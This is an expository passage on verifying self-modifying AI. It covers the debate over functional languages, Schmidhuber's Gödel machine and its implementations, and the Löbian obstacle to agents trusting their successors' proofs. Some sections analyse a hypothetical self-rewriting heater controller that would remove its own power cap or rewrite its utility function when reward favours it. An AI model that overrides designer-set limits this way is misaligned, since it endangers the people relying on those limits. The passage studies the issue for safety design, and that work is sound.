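How much the top layer can guarantee depends on the requirement. It can enforce the cap without any information from the layers below, but a rule to switch the heater off when there is smoke depends on a smoke detector. If the detector's code is unverified and fails to report smoke, the top layer will keep the heater on in a burning room, and its proof will still hold. For a general AI, nearly every requirement worth having seems to depend on the lower layers in this way, because the top layer gets information about the world only through them.

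Layers would also make the programming language less important, because only the top layer would need one suited to proof. Helm's list mentions deep learning just once, in its last line, among several further subjects to look into. Most of what a deep-learning system can do comes from a very large set of learned numbers. Its builders could write the program that uses those numbers in Haskell and prove that it does all the multiplications correctly, but they would learn very little about what the system will decide.

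### Whether the functional label matters

The first objection to Helm's advice came in the comments on his list. A commenter known as Jim told Helm that the distinction between functional and imperative languages "is not a real one". Even if it were, he said, other things matter more for proof: how complex a language is, how good its type system is, and how many badly designed features it has in obscure corners. He also thought the topic tended to turn discussions among programmers into something like political arguments. (The long thread that followed did his prediction no harm.)

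Helm replied that a distinction can be real even when some cases fall in between. Programmers can write in a functional style in Python and in an imperative style in Haskell, but he thought machines could still check functional code more easily, both on average and at best. He accepted that a badly written functional program can be harder to check than a well-designed imperative one. He also argued that a first course in functional programming introduces students to types and the structure of programs, while a first imperative course usually teaches them to rely on side effects. Most students take many imperative courses and no functional ones, so he saw his recommendation as a correction.

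In a later comment, Jim said the two styles differ mainly in how programmers handle collections of data, and that most languages allow either. He argued that most changes to stored values follow a dozen or so familiar patterns that a programmer could just as well write without them. He mentioned a tool that automatically translates C# code from one style to the other, and added that anyone who wants to prove complicated things about programs will need such tools anyway.

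Other commenters discussed whether such translations make the distinction pointless, and the heater shows why they don't settle much either way. Here is the version with a shared limit, written without any side effects:

```
power(memory)   = min(memory.limit, 5 × (20 − memory.t))
defrost(memory) = a copy of memory in which limit is 120
```

Both functions do nothing except return a result. But if the program runs defrost and passes the resulting memory to power at −10 degrees, the heater still gets 120 watts. The translation makes the problem easier to see, but the programmer still has to prove that no function returns a memory with a limit above 100, which is the same work as before.

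Giving defrost a type that doesn't include the limit would help, because the compiler would then reject any attempt to change it. This supports Jim, since the protection comes from the type system. An imperative language can offer similar protection. SPARK, a restricted version of the imperative language Ada, leaves out or controls the features that make proofs difficult, and engineers had been using it for safety-critical software for years. Helm's own suggestions, Haskell and Scheme, are both called functional, but they give a verifier very different amounts of help. Haskell records side effects in its types. Scheme has a command for changing a variable and doesn't check types before the program runs, so a Scheme routine can change the heater's limit about as easily as a C routine can.

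Helm's claim that machines can't efficiently check imperative code was also out of date. Necula and Lee had automatically proved assembly-language programs safe in 1996, and in 2009 a team had completed a proof about seL4, an operating-system kernel written in C. However, people who verify such systems often describe them in functional terms first. For example, Sawada modeled a processor design as about 170 functions in ACL2, whose language has no side effects, even though a chip does almost nothing except change stored values. So a functional language can be very useful for stating and proving things about a machine that isn't functional.

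There is a better argument for Helm's advice than the one he gave, and it does depend on self-modification. If functions can't have side effects, adding a new one doesn't change the results of the old ones, so the old proofs still hold. When routines share variables, a new routine might invalidate an earlier proof, and the verifier has to rule that out every time. The extra work is moderate for a program that people write once, but it could make proving every change impractical for a program that rewrites itself a million times. Helm also expected the first AIs to run on many processors at once, and a commenter pointed out that imperative code is hard to reason about in that setting, which is one of the main reasons for choosing a functional language.

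Even so, how a function runs matters as well as what it returns. Another commenter had once written a function in XSLT, a functional language for transforming documents, that called itself so many times that it used up the memory available for such calls. He got round the limit by pasting the function's code into itself eight times. A third complained that Haskell hides the order in which a program does its work, which people need to know to find mistakes. A proof that the heater formula returns at most 100 is no help if the program runs out of memory before it returns anything. A new function that uses too much memory can stop the old ones from working, even though every proof about their results remains valid. A verifier would have to prove limits on time and memory use separately, and Haskell makes both hard to predict.

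### Why MIRI left verification to others

In November 2014 MIRI replaced Helm's list with a research guide by Nate Soares, which dropped functional programming along with algorithms, numerical analysis, parallel computing and machine learning. When a reader asked about the changes, Soares said that the two documents mostly had different aims. Helm had listed subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, before MIRI turned to technical research. Soares listed only what people needed to understand the research MIRI was now doing. He gave no sign of having changed his mind about which languages are easier to verify.

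That research concerned idealized agents and used very little code. One of its main topics was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an agent has in trusting its successors' proofs. The obstacle arises from the agent's logic, so it would occur in any programming language.

In MIRI's technical agenda, published the same year, Soares and Fallenstein gave a separate reason for leaving out program verification. They called its techniques "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but they wanted to work on problems that few others were studying, and verification already had an active research community. This was a sensible division of labour for a group with only three full-time researchers. But it assumed that the verification community would produce what a self-modifying AI needs, when that community mostly worked on programs that do not change once proved correct.

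The agenda also ordered the questions differently from Helm's list. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that to be confident in a system, people need to understand exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular system will solve it. People can work on the first question straight away, but the second has to wait until there is a design. They compared the situation to chess in 1950, when Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play by searching a tree of possible moves. The full search was far too large to carry out, but without this idea it would have been hard to say what a practical chess program was approximating. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, MIRI had moved its effort from reducing the risk added by each rewrite to reducing the risk shared by all of them.

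Soares and Fallenstein's agenda also gave priority to work that people can't safely hand over to an AI. They didn't apply this test to verification, but it supports the same choice. By this test, people could leave finding proofs to a later AI, because a proof can be checked without trusting its author, but they would need to write the specification themselves.

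## The Gödel machine (2003), which rewrites itself only after a proof

MIRI's writers argued that a self-modifying AI should prove things about its own rewrites, but they never designed one that did. Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, had already published such a design in *Gödel Machines* in September 2003. His machine can rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected total reward. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

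The heater's proof-before-rewrite rule would accept a controller that always returned 0. A Gödel machine rewarded for warmth would reject it, because a cold room yields less reward. But the machine has no separate list of forbidden actions, so a limit on power constrains it only to the extent that breaking the limit reduces its reward.

### The parts of the machine

The software starts with two programs that take turns on one computer. The solver does the useful work, such as controlling a heater, and can be any existing program, good or bad. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the whole system, itself included, and for proofs that they are worth making. The machine runs for T time steps, and its utility function u gives the total reward it can expect from now until the end:

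u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's complete internal state, Env is the state of its surroundings, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The designer may choose a different function, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

The searcher reasons from axioms stored in the machine's own software:

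- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's state. One of Schmidhuber's examples concerns the pointer that marks the next instruction, which goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the reward for each kind of input, such as points for a warm room.
- Environment axioms restrict how the surroundings can respond to the machine's outputs, such as how fast a room warms at a given power.
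- Axioms of arithmetic and probability allow calculation with uncertain quantities.
- Initial-state axioms record the software as it was at the first step.
- Utility axioms define u.

The initial-state axioms are part of the software they describe. Schmidhuber answers the apparent circularity by noting that a program can contain what it needs to reproduce its own text, as programs that print themselves do. All the axioms belong to the machine's trusted base, and the utility function u serves as the specification.

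### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose the solver is the heater formula min(100, 5 × (20 − t)), and the machine earns points for keeping the room warm. The searcher runs many short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, each for a limited time. A proof technique can write a candidate rewrite, called switchprog, and build a proof using a few special instructions. One instruction copies an axiom into the proof, and another applies a rule of logic to two earlier theorems. A technique can't write arbitrary lines into the proof, so every line follows from the axioms, and checking the proof takes almost no extra work.

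The machine can also add observations through an instruction that turns the current contents of part of the memory into a dated theorem, such as "the thermometer reading was 10 degrees at step 7,775,555". The date matters because reading takes time. In Schmidhuber's example, the observation begins 5,555 steps earlier, at step 7,770,000. The instruction adds no theorem if reading the memory might change it, as it would for the instruction's own counters, because a theorem about a value that has already changed could make the proof inconsistent.

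Eventually a proof technique writes a switchprog that replaces 5 with 8, and proves that running it at some future step t₁ is worth more than not running it. The instruction "check" confirms that the theorem has the required form and that there is still time before t₁. It then changes a one-bit variable, switchbit, from 0 to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and transfers control to switchprog, which overwrites the formula. The software has no other way to set switchbit or start switchprog.

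### Switching now against searching on

The theorem that permits a rewrite is called the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means that the machine's state at step t₁ stays the same except for switchbit, which takes the value shown. The formula means that the machine's expected reward from t₁ onwards is higher if it runs switchprog at t₁ than if it continues with its present software. Continuing includes searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side must account for any the searcher would find later.

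For example, suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left, and the old heater formula earns 10 points an hour while the new one earns 12. Any rewrite takes an hour, during which the machine earns nothing and doesn't search. If the searcher would never find anything else, waiting would earn 10,000 points and switching would earn 11,988 (999 × 12), so the target theorem is true.

Now suppose that another 100 hours of searching would turn up a formula worth 15 points an hour. The result then depends on whether the rewrite leaves the searcher in place:

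| Choice | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the better formula | 100 × 10 + 899 × 15 | 14,485 |
| Switch now and delete the searcher | 999 × 12 | 11,988 |
| Switch now and keep the searcher | 100 × 12 + 898 × 15 | 14,670 |

The target theorem is false for the rewrite that deletes the searcher and true for the one that keeps it. The machine needs to prove only that making a rewrite will bring more reward than not making it, without working out either total. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's routines. If installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile.

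The same arithmetic shows that a reward protects a limit only weakly. Suppose an uncapped heater formula would earn 13 points an hour, with a 1% chance over 999 hours of one fire that deducts 10,000 points. Its expected total would be 12,987 − 100, or 12,887 points, compared with 11,988 for the capped formula, so the machine would remove the cap if it could prove these figures. The penalty for a fire would have to exceed 99,900 points before the capped formula had the higher expected total. A designer who wants the limit to hold absolutely has to write that requirement into u.

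### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that whenever the machine rewrites itself because it has proved a target theorem, running switchprog then has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This result, which he called the global optimality theorem, holds for any utility function that the designer can state formally, provided that the axioms are consistent.

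The proof is short. The machine can either switch now or go on searching, and the value of going on already includes every rewrite that the search would find. If waiting for one of those rewrites were better than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it. Schmidhuber's point was that the machine will not take a small improvement now if doing so means losing a larger one later.

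But the theorem guarantees optimality only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and searcher. Suppose there is a heater formula worth 20 points an hour that the searcher would not find in 1,000 hours. This formula has no effect on the comparison, so the machine can make a "globally optimal" switch to one worth 12. The theorem also doesn't imply that the machine will ever rewrite itself, because it holds even if the machine finds no proofs.

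Assuming consistency is also not enough to guarantee what people would want from the theorem. Consistent axioms can still describe a computer or a room that doesn't exist. The machine's proofs would then be valid, but its rewrites could reduce the reward it actually receives.

### Why even the searcher can change

Unlike the self-modifying heater, which could change its formula but not its checker, the Gödel machine has no protected software. Its axioms describe the searcher's code along with everything else, so the searcher can prove things about itself, and switchprog can overwrite the searcher.

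Schmidhuber wanted the machine to be able to rewrite its own proof searcher so that it could become faster. Marcus Hutter had already designed general problem solvers that search for proofs, but their proof searchers were fixed, so they could never remove their own inefficiencies, which Schmidhuber put at factors typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle find a faster searcher and install it.

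A bad new searcher could later make destructive changes. Schmidhuber addresses this by having u count all reward until the end of the machine's life. If a new searcher would install a ruinous heater formula 500 hours from now, the loss already counts against the rewrite that installs the searcher. One proof therefore has to cover the rewrite and everything that follows from it, and the machine needs no second system to watch over the first. *Gödel Machines* does not discuss Löb's theorem, which is an obstacle to such a proof when the new searcher itself acts on proofs.

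The utility function has the same protection. The machine can't replace u with a function that assigns enormous rewards for nothing, because it evaluates the replacement by the old u. It could still adopt a new utility function if that would bring more reward as measured by the old one. It could even delete the searcher. Schmidhuber gives the case of an environment that rewards the machine for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, where most of its software would only slow it down.

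### Good rewrites it can't prove, and bad ones it can

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If one of these is that a particular rewrite would help, the machine won't make that rewrite. One can even construct environments in which the machine can never prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber didn't think Rice's theorem made this limitation much worse, because it concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

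He also argued that these limits should not worry anyone, since if a rewrite has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This isn't convincing, because people often adopt changes that have worked well in trials, without any proof. So did the self-modifying learning programs he and his colleagues built in the 1990s, which from time to time undid any changes that hadn't been followed by faster reward. He called the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the older programs had actually been run, and by his account one of them solved a task with far more possible states than most in the literature.

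Wrong axioms are more dangerous than missing proofs, because they can lead the machine to install a harmful rewrite. If the axioms overstate what the heater's wiring can take, the machine may prove that removing the cap is worthwhile and then burn out the wiring.

This problem is worse for the Gödel machine than for the proof Yudkowsky and colleagues had hoped for, which was only about what an agent is trying to do. The Gödel machine's target theorem is about reward, which usually depends on the world, so its proof needs assumptions about rooms, wiring and whether people leave windows open. Schmidhuber replied to this sort of worry that the axioms can include probability theory. That lets the machine calculate with uncertain quantities, but the designer still chooses the range of possible worlds. Axioms that allow almost any world are less likely to be wrong, but they make it harder to prove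 that 8 is better than 5.

Schmidhuber considered unreliable hardware. He suggested a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with a stated probability, and thought this might be the most realistic approach, since any physical computer makes errors. He left the details open.

### The cost of finding a proof

The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their length. If the techniques are written with K different instructions, one that is l instructions long gets a share of K⁻ˡ. The search proceeds in rounds, each twice as long as the one before, and in every round each technique starts again and runs until it has used up its share. A technique that needs f steps to produce its proof therefore finishes after roughly

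f × Kˡ

steps of searching in total.

Suppose K is 10, the proof takes 1,000 steps to produce, and the computer runs a billion steps a second. If the shortest suitable technique is 10 instructions long, the search takes about 10¹³ steps, or just under three hours. If it is 20 instructions long, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or three million years. A proof that a new heater formula will earn more reward would have to deal with the processor, the program and the room, and 20 instructions seem very unlikely to be enough to generate it.

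Schmidhuber proved that this method is asymptotically optimal. If some fast technique can solve a whole class of proof problems, the search takes at most a constant factor longer than that technique, however hard the problems get. The constant is Kˡ, so the three million years are compatible with the theorem. Schmidhuber had criticized Hutter's methods for hiding enormous constants in the same way. He answered that a Gödel machine can escape its constant by rewriting its searcher, after which the original method no longer matters. But the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed.

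Schmidhuber had several ideas for getting the machine started. Limited rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. For example, if an agent's fridge is empty at 8.00 and the shops close at 8.30, it may be able to prove that it should leave now without having planned the best route. Once the machine has found one proof, it can reuse parts of the technique that found it. Schmidhuber also described a task in which the first proof is short because the solver begins with a very long set-up phase that earns no reward, when the machine could be earning rewards by pressing a lever. He ended the paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms, so that the searcher wouldn't have to prove them from scratch. He didn't have an answer, and whether a practical machine is possible depends largely on it.

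Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, commented that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating". If a Gödel machine would amount to general AI, building one must be at least as hard as building general AI, and nearly all of the difficulty lies in the searcher. Zhang noted that the solver is only a starting point.

### Turning the design into a program

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) wrote in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had fully implemented the design in the eight years since its first version. Bas Steunebrink was a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, and the two were trying to build a Gödel machine but had found the original description awkward to program. It added up rewards over future time steps without representing the instructions that would run during those steps. The target theorem mentioned switchbit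 but not the program that switchbit would start. The description was also unclear about how the machine's state should encode its knowledge of the environment, its lifetime and its rewards.

They solved these problems with continuations, an idea from the theory of programming languages. A continuation is an explicit description of what a running program still has to do. For the heater it might be "work out the power, and if it is above zero switch the heater on, otherwise switch it off". The machine can reason about this description as it stands and look into the two branches only when it needs to. The target theorem then compares two continuations from the same expected state s:

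u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})

The scheduler alternates between the solver and the searcher, so running it means continuing as before. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber stressed that the utility function u must come from the machine making the comparison, even if the state being compared contains a different one. Otherwise a rewrite could score higher just by changing how the machine scores it.

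The new form also suggested a more direct way to search. The machine could propose a switchprog, perhaps using compiler optimizations, and run both continuations on a copy of its state until it had determined whether the inequality held or run out of time. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber claimed that adding a searcher to an existing program in this way is always harmless, because until the first rewrite the searcher only takes a fixed share of the computer's time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. But they warned that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would turn itself into a poor program. Wrong axioms could have the same effect, so their claim seems to hold only until the first rewrite.

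### The language it needed

In a Gödel machine, every proof about a rewrite has to follow from axioms that describe what each instruction in the programming language does. A large language such as C++ would need many axioms, any of which might be wrong, and proofs about its programs would be long. A small language with simple rules keeps both the axioms and the proofs manageable.

The machine must also be able to read and change its own running state, including the values of its variables and the work it still has to do, because the target theorem is about that state. Modern languages mostly hide this state on purpose. Steunebrink explained in an interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that hiding it makes guarantees about safety and performance easier to give, since self-modifying programs had turned out to be error-prone.

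Steunebrink and Schmidhuber therefore invented their own language and built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, to run it. They also discussed using Scheme, one of the two languages that Helm later recommended. Scheme is a form of Lisp, so its programs can edit one another, and it is close to the lambda calculus, a very small mathematical theory of functions. A Scheme program that runs inside two nested interpreters, both written in Scheme, can inspect and change everything about itself, though very slowly. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber eventually wanted a Gödel machine written in assembly language, which could improve any compiled program. Code in an ordinary computer's memory can already read and overwrite itself. But before anyone could build the assembly version, somebody would have to write axioms for a real processor's whole instruction set.

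Their chapter *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), discusses the nested interpreters again and describes a functional self-reflective system.

By October 2013 Steunebrink had a system called Sleight, which translated Scheme into a simpler code and ran that code on a virtual machine. A Sleight program could read and change all its variables, its own code and its call stack (the record of which functions are waiting for others to finish). It could also do this to other programs running at the same time. A program could easily cripple itself, but Steunebrink said it could not crash the virtual machine.

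Some earlier languages of this kind were, in theory, an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below, so a program could redefine its own language by moving up a level. Steunebrink objected that the meaning of a program in such a tower is either circular or has no foundation, because each interpreter's behaviour depends on the next one up. Sleight used an older technique to get the same effect with a single interpreter and a stack of saved states, which Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". This is important for a system that has to prove things about itself, because its axioms can't go on describing one interpreter after another forever.

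Sleight only partly supports Helm's hope for functional languages. It started from Scheme, and continuations come from the same tradition. But Helm's main argument was that functional programs avoid side effects. That argument doesn't apply to Sleight, whose programs could alter almost anything at any moment. Sleight was suitable because its rules were simple.

### How far the work got

Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time could be considered solved. He had divided the virtual machine's work into very small blocks, and a program could interrupt itself between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, it had about 50 million opportunities a second to do so.

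The proofs were much less advanced. He was still working on encoding Sleight's rules inside a program that Sleight itself would run. The searcher needs this encoding before it can prove anything about its own code. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are normally built on the assumption that the thing they reason about doesn't change. In a Gödel machine, the prover would be part of the running code it was reasoning about, and would have limited time and memory. He reported no case in which the system had proved a rewrite useful and installed it.

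Steunebrink was collaborating with MIRI on this work, but he said he was "not too optimistic" that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for results. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, with frequent tests and corrections. He was also working on AERA, which is built on Replicode and relies on experience rather than proof.

No one seems to have built a complete Gödel machine yet. At least one later proposal, for a version that would design software and hardware, left the implementation to future work. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that rewrites itself, tests its changes instead of requiring proofs.

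## Tiling agents and Löb's theorem (2013), on trusting a successor's proofs

Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle to building a Gödel machine, since the machine may have to approve a new proof searcher without seeing the proofs it will later find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem separately in a 2013 draft paper for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. There, an agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very like itself, with the same goals, so that the design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. If every generation uses the same axioms, trust between them depends on proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that the original agent trusts its descendants if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

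### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agents in the paper are much simpler than a Gödel machine. Each has a goal G and a logic T, and takes an action b only after proving this statement in T:

b → G

The arrow means "if … then", so the agent has to prove that if it does b, the goal is achieved. For the heater controller, G might be "the power never exceeds 100 watts", and b might be installing min(100, 8 × (20 − t)). If the agent finds no proof, it keeps its current formula.

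Suppose an agent A considers building a successor B, which will take over the heater and follow the same rule with the same logic. Building B is itself an action, so A must first prove that if it builds B, the power will never exceed 100 watts. The natural argument has four steps:

1. A examines B's code and proves that B takes an action b only if T proves b → G.
2. Suppose that B takes some action b. Then T proves b → G.
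3. Whatever T proves is true, so b → G is true.
4. B has done b, so the goal is achieved.

People make the inference in step 3 whenever they rely on a proof checker. But A can use that inference only if T proves it, because A acts only on proofs in T.

A wouldn't need step 3 if it could work out that B would install min(100, 9 × (20 − t)), because it could then prove that formula safe and ignore B's reasons for choosing it. But the point of building a better successor is that it will find things its builder hasn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required a theory of trust to cover cases in which one agent can't predict another's actions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that a writer can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

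The same problem arises with a long series of rewrites. A can't examine the code of its millionth descendant, because nobody has designed it yet. A has to argue that B will build only safe successors, which will build only safe successors in turn, and that argument uses step 3 at every generation.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules out step 3. Write □S for "S is provable in T". Step 3 requires T to prove □S → S for every statement S of the form b → G. Löb's theorem is that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. So T can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove.

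The theorem holds for any logic that includes enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. The proof uses three facts about such a logic:

- Recording: if T proves X, then T proves □X, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation.
- Chaining: T proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, then Y is provable, since one can put the two proofs together.
- Self-recording: T proves □X → □□X, which is the recording fact expressed inside T.

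It also needs a statement L that refers to itself. Gödel's method constructs an L for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → S. In words, L is true exactly when "if L is provable, then S" is true. The construction is similar to a program that prints its own text.

Now assume that T proves □S → S. Then T proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → S), because L is equivalent to □L → S.
2. □(L → (□L → S)), by recording line 1.
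3. □L → □(□L → S), by chaining.
4. □L → (□□L → □S), by chaining again.
5. □L → □□L, by self-recording.
6. □L → □S, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → S, from line 6 and the assumption that □S → S.
8. L, because line 7 is equivalent to L.
9. □L, by recording line 8.
10. S, from lines 7 and 9.

Only line 7 uses the assumption. The other lines hold for any statement S, true or false. If S is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent logic can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

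In the heater example, let S be "if the controller installs 8 × (20 − t), the power never exceeds 100 watts". If T proved step 3 for every action, it would prove □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove S. The agent could then install the uncapped formula, which gives 120 watts at 5 degrees. The same argument works for every other action, so an agent whose logic guaranteed its own proofs would approve anything. This Löbian obstacle prevents the designer from solving the problem by adding step 3 to T as an axiom.

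### A chain of three agents

A logic can, however, guarantee the proofs of a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with an added set of axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ with similar axioms about T₁. Löb's theorem permits this because no logic in the series guarantees its own proofs, only those of a weaker one. Three agents that use them can form a chain:

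| Agent | Logic | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A₂ | T₂, which includes "whatever T₁ proves is true" | A₁ |
| A₁ | T₁, which includes "whatever T₀ proves is true" | A₀ |
| A₀ | T₀, ordinary arithmetic | none that acts on proofs in T₀ |

A₂ can use the four-step argument to approve A₁, because T₂ contains the version of step 3 it needs. A₁ can approve A₀ in the same way. A₀ can still give the heater a new formula, but it can't approve a successor as strong as itself.

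A designer who wants a million generations can start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, or combine all the numbered logics into one, usually called T_ω, which guarantees each of them. An agent using T_ω doesn't have to decide in advance how many generations there will be, but when it builds a successor, it has to choose a particular logic from the list, such as the ten-thousandth, and the countdown starts from there. Extending the list beyond T_ω doesn't help, because every countdown still ends after finitely many steps.

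Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, suppose a controller searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and supplies 150 watts if it finds one. A₁ can prove this controller safe because T₁ proves that arithmetic is consistent. A₀, the next generation, can't, although the controller is just as safe. The example is impractical, but it is odd for a self-improving system to become worse at judging its own improvements.

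An agent that rewrites only the heater's formula and keeps its original proof checker doesn't use up a level. The obstacle appears when the agent tries to replace the checker, or to hand over its own job to another agent that checks proofs independently.

### What the programming language can change

Only step 1 of A's four-step argument depends on the programming language. In that step, A has to prove that B never acts without a proof, which is easier if B's code is easy to reason about. In Haskell, the types could show that only one function in B can set the heater's power. In C, A might have to rule out every stray memory write that could also set it. Following Helm's advice to write the first self-modifying AIs in functional languages could therefore make this step much shorter.

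Changing the programming language doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because the obstacle lies in the logic. Step 3 is a claim about T, and Löb's proof doesn't involve B's code. If a programmer translated both agents from C into Haskell, A's argument would fail at the same place. Changing the proof assistant wouldn't help either, since Coq, Lean and HOL all use logics strong enough for the theorem to apply.

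### An infinite descending series of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle. One is to replace the tower of logics with an endless descending series of theories, each of which guarantees the next. The simplest version fails because Löb's theorem applies again if arithmetic can prove that every theory in the series guarantees its successor. The remedy is to add an exception that never applies but that arithmetic can't rule out.

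A suitable exception concerns ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, on which most mathematicians rely. One can encode any proof as a whole number, and nobody has ever found a number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Define the series as follows:

T(n) = arithmetic, plus "unless n encodes a contradiction in ZFC, whatever T(n + 1) proves is true"

An agent using T(0) can check by calculation that 0 doesn't encode a contradiction. It then has the version of step 3 it needs to approve a successor using T(1). That successor can check 1 and approve a successor using T(2). If ZFC is consistent, the series never stops.

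The theories are consistent if ZFC is. If some number k encoded a contradiction, T(k) would add nothing to arithmetic, and the theories before it would form an ordinary tower of k levels. ZFC can't rule this out, since by Gödel's theorem it can't prove its own consistency.

The cost is that every theory in the series proves that ZFC contains a contradiction. Call this statement D, and let P be the statement "every T(n) proves D". The proof uses Löb's theorem:

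1. Each T(n) proves P → D. If P holds, then T(n + 1) proves D. Either n encodes a contradiction, in which case D is true, or T(n) can rely on T(n + 1), in which case D is also true.
2. If arithmetic proves P, then every T(n) proves P as well, and hence D, which makes P true. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P. So every T(n) proves D.

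An agent of this kind therefore believes that its line of trusted successors will eventually end, though not at any particular number. This false belief has practical consequences. Suppose a controller keeps the heater off until a computer search finds a contradiction in ZFC, then switches it on. The agent can prove that this controller will eventually heat the room, but if ZFC is consistent, the room will stay cold for ever.

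A limit on power is safer because consistency alone rules out a false proof that a controller respects the limit, as with the uncapped formula earlier. The descending series could suit an agent whose only task was to respect such limits, but it is a poor basis for an agent that also has to get something done.

### Safe for κ more steps

The other method in the paper avoids the false belief by promising less. Programmers use the term parametric polymorphism for code that leaves a type open and works for whichever type one supplies. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version leaves a number open. It adds a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) to arithmetic, standing for a whole number that the theory doesn't specify. The resulting theory, T(κ), has an extra rule:

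If T(κ) proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The goal changes too. The agent no longer has to prove that the heater is safe for ever, only that it is safe for κ more steps. A can then approve a successor B that uses exactly the same theory:

1. B acts only on a proof that its action keeps the heater safe for κ steps from that moment.
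2. If κ is greater than 0, the extra rule allows A to conclude that B's action keeps the heater safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. A checks for itself that the heater is safe during the one step it takes to build B. Together with the κ − 1 steps that follow, this makes κ.
4. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

If κ were 3, A would rely on B's proof for only two steps after the handover. But B requires three steps of safety from the moment it acts, and so does its successor. The period the proofs cover moves forward with each generation, so the agents don't count down as they do in the tower.

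Everything T(κ) proves is true for every whole number κ. When κ is 0, the extra rule has no effect, so everything the theory proves is true for 0. The rule for 1 relies only on what has been established for 0, so everything the theory proves is also true for 1, and so on through the whole numbers. A person can therefore conclude that a heater proved safe for κ more steps is safe for any number of steps.

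The agent can't draw that conclusion. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the extra rule would guarantee that every provable statement that doesn't mention κ is true, and Löb's theorem would make the theory inconsistent. So A approves B without being able to prove that the heater will be safe for even one step after the handover.

The method also handles goals with a deadline poorly. Suppose the agent had to prove that the room would reach 20 degrees within κ steps. Since κ might be 0, it would have to prove that the room was already at 20 degrees. Much like the descending series, the method therefore suits limits that must hold at every step. It was still precise enough for researchers to implement a version in the HOL proof assistant.

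### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect this difficulty to prevent anyone from building AI. They deliberately kept their agents simple and used the obstacle to show that nobody had a satisfactory account of how a reasoning system should trust an improved version of itself. They thought their technical solutions only partly addressed the underlying puzzle.

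An engineer could reasonably decide never to replace the checker. This makes the system somewhat slower and prevents it from adopting a stronger logic, but people have only one checker to examine carefully. An engineer could also require less than step 3. The theorem prover Milawa replaces its own checker after proving that the new one accepts only what the original logic could already prove, which is weaker than proving that everything it accepts is true.

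*The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* argues that the problem still affects AI systems viewed as "simulators", which act out characters that might in turn simulate further characters. A designer would want the whole hierarchy to be safe, however deep, but according to the essay, a formal guarantee of this is probably impossible without overcoming the obstacle. The essay raises the possibility of limiting the depth instead, or settling for informal guarantees of high certainty. Limiting the depth would suit the tower of logics, because ten generations need only ten levels. However, the obstacle applies directly only to systems that act on proofs, and present language models don't generate text that way.

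### Agents that reason with probabilities

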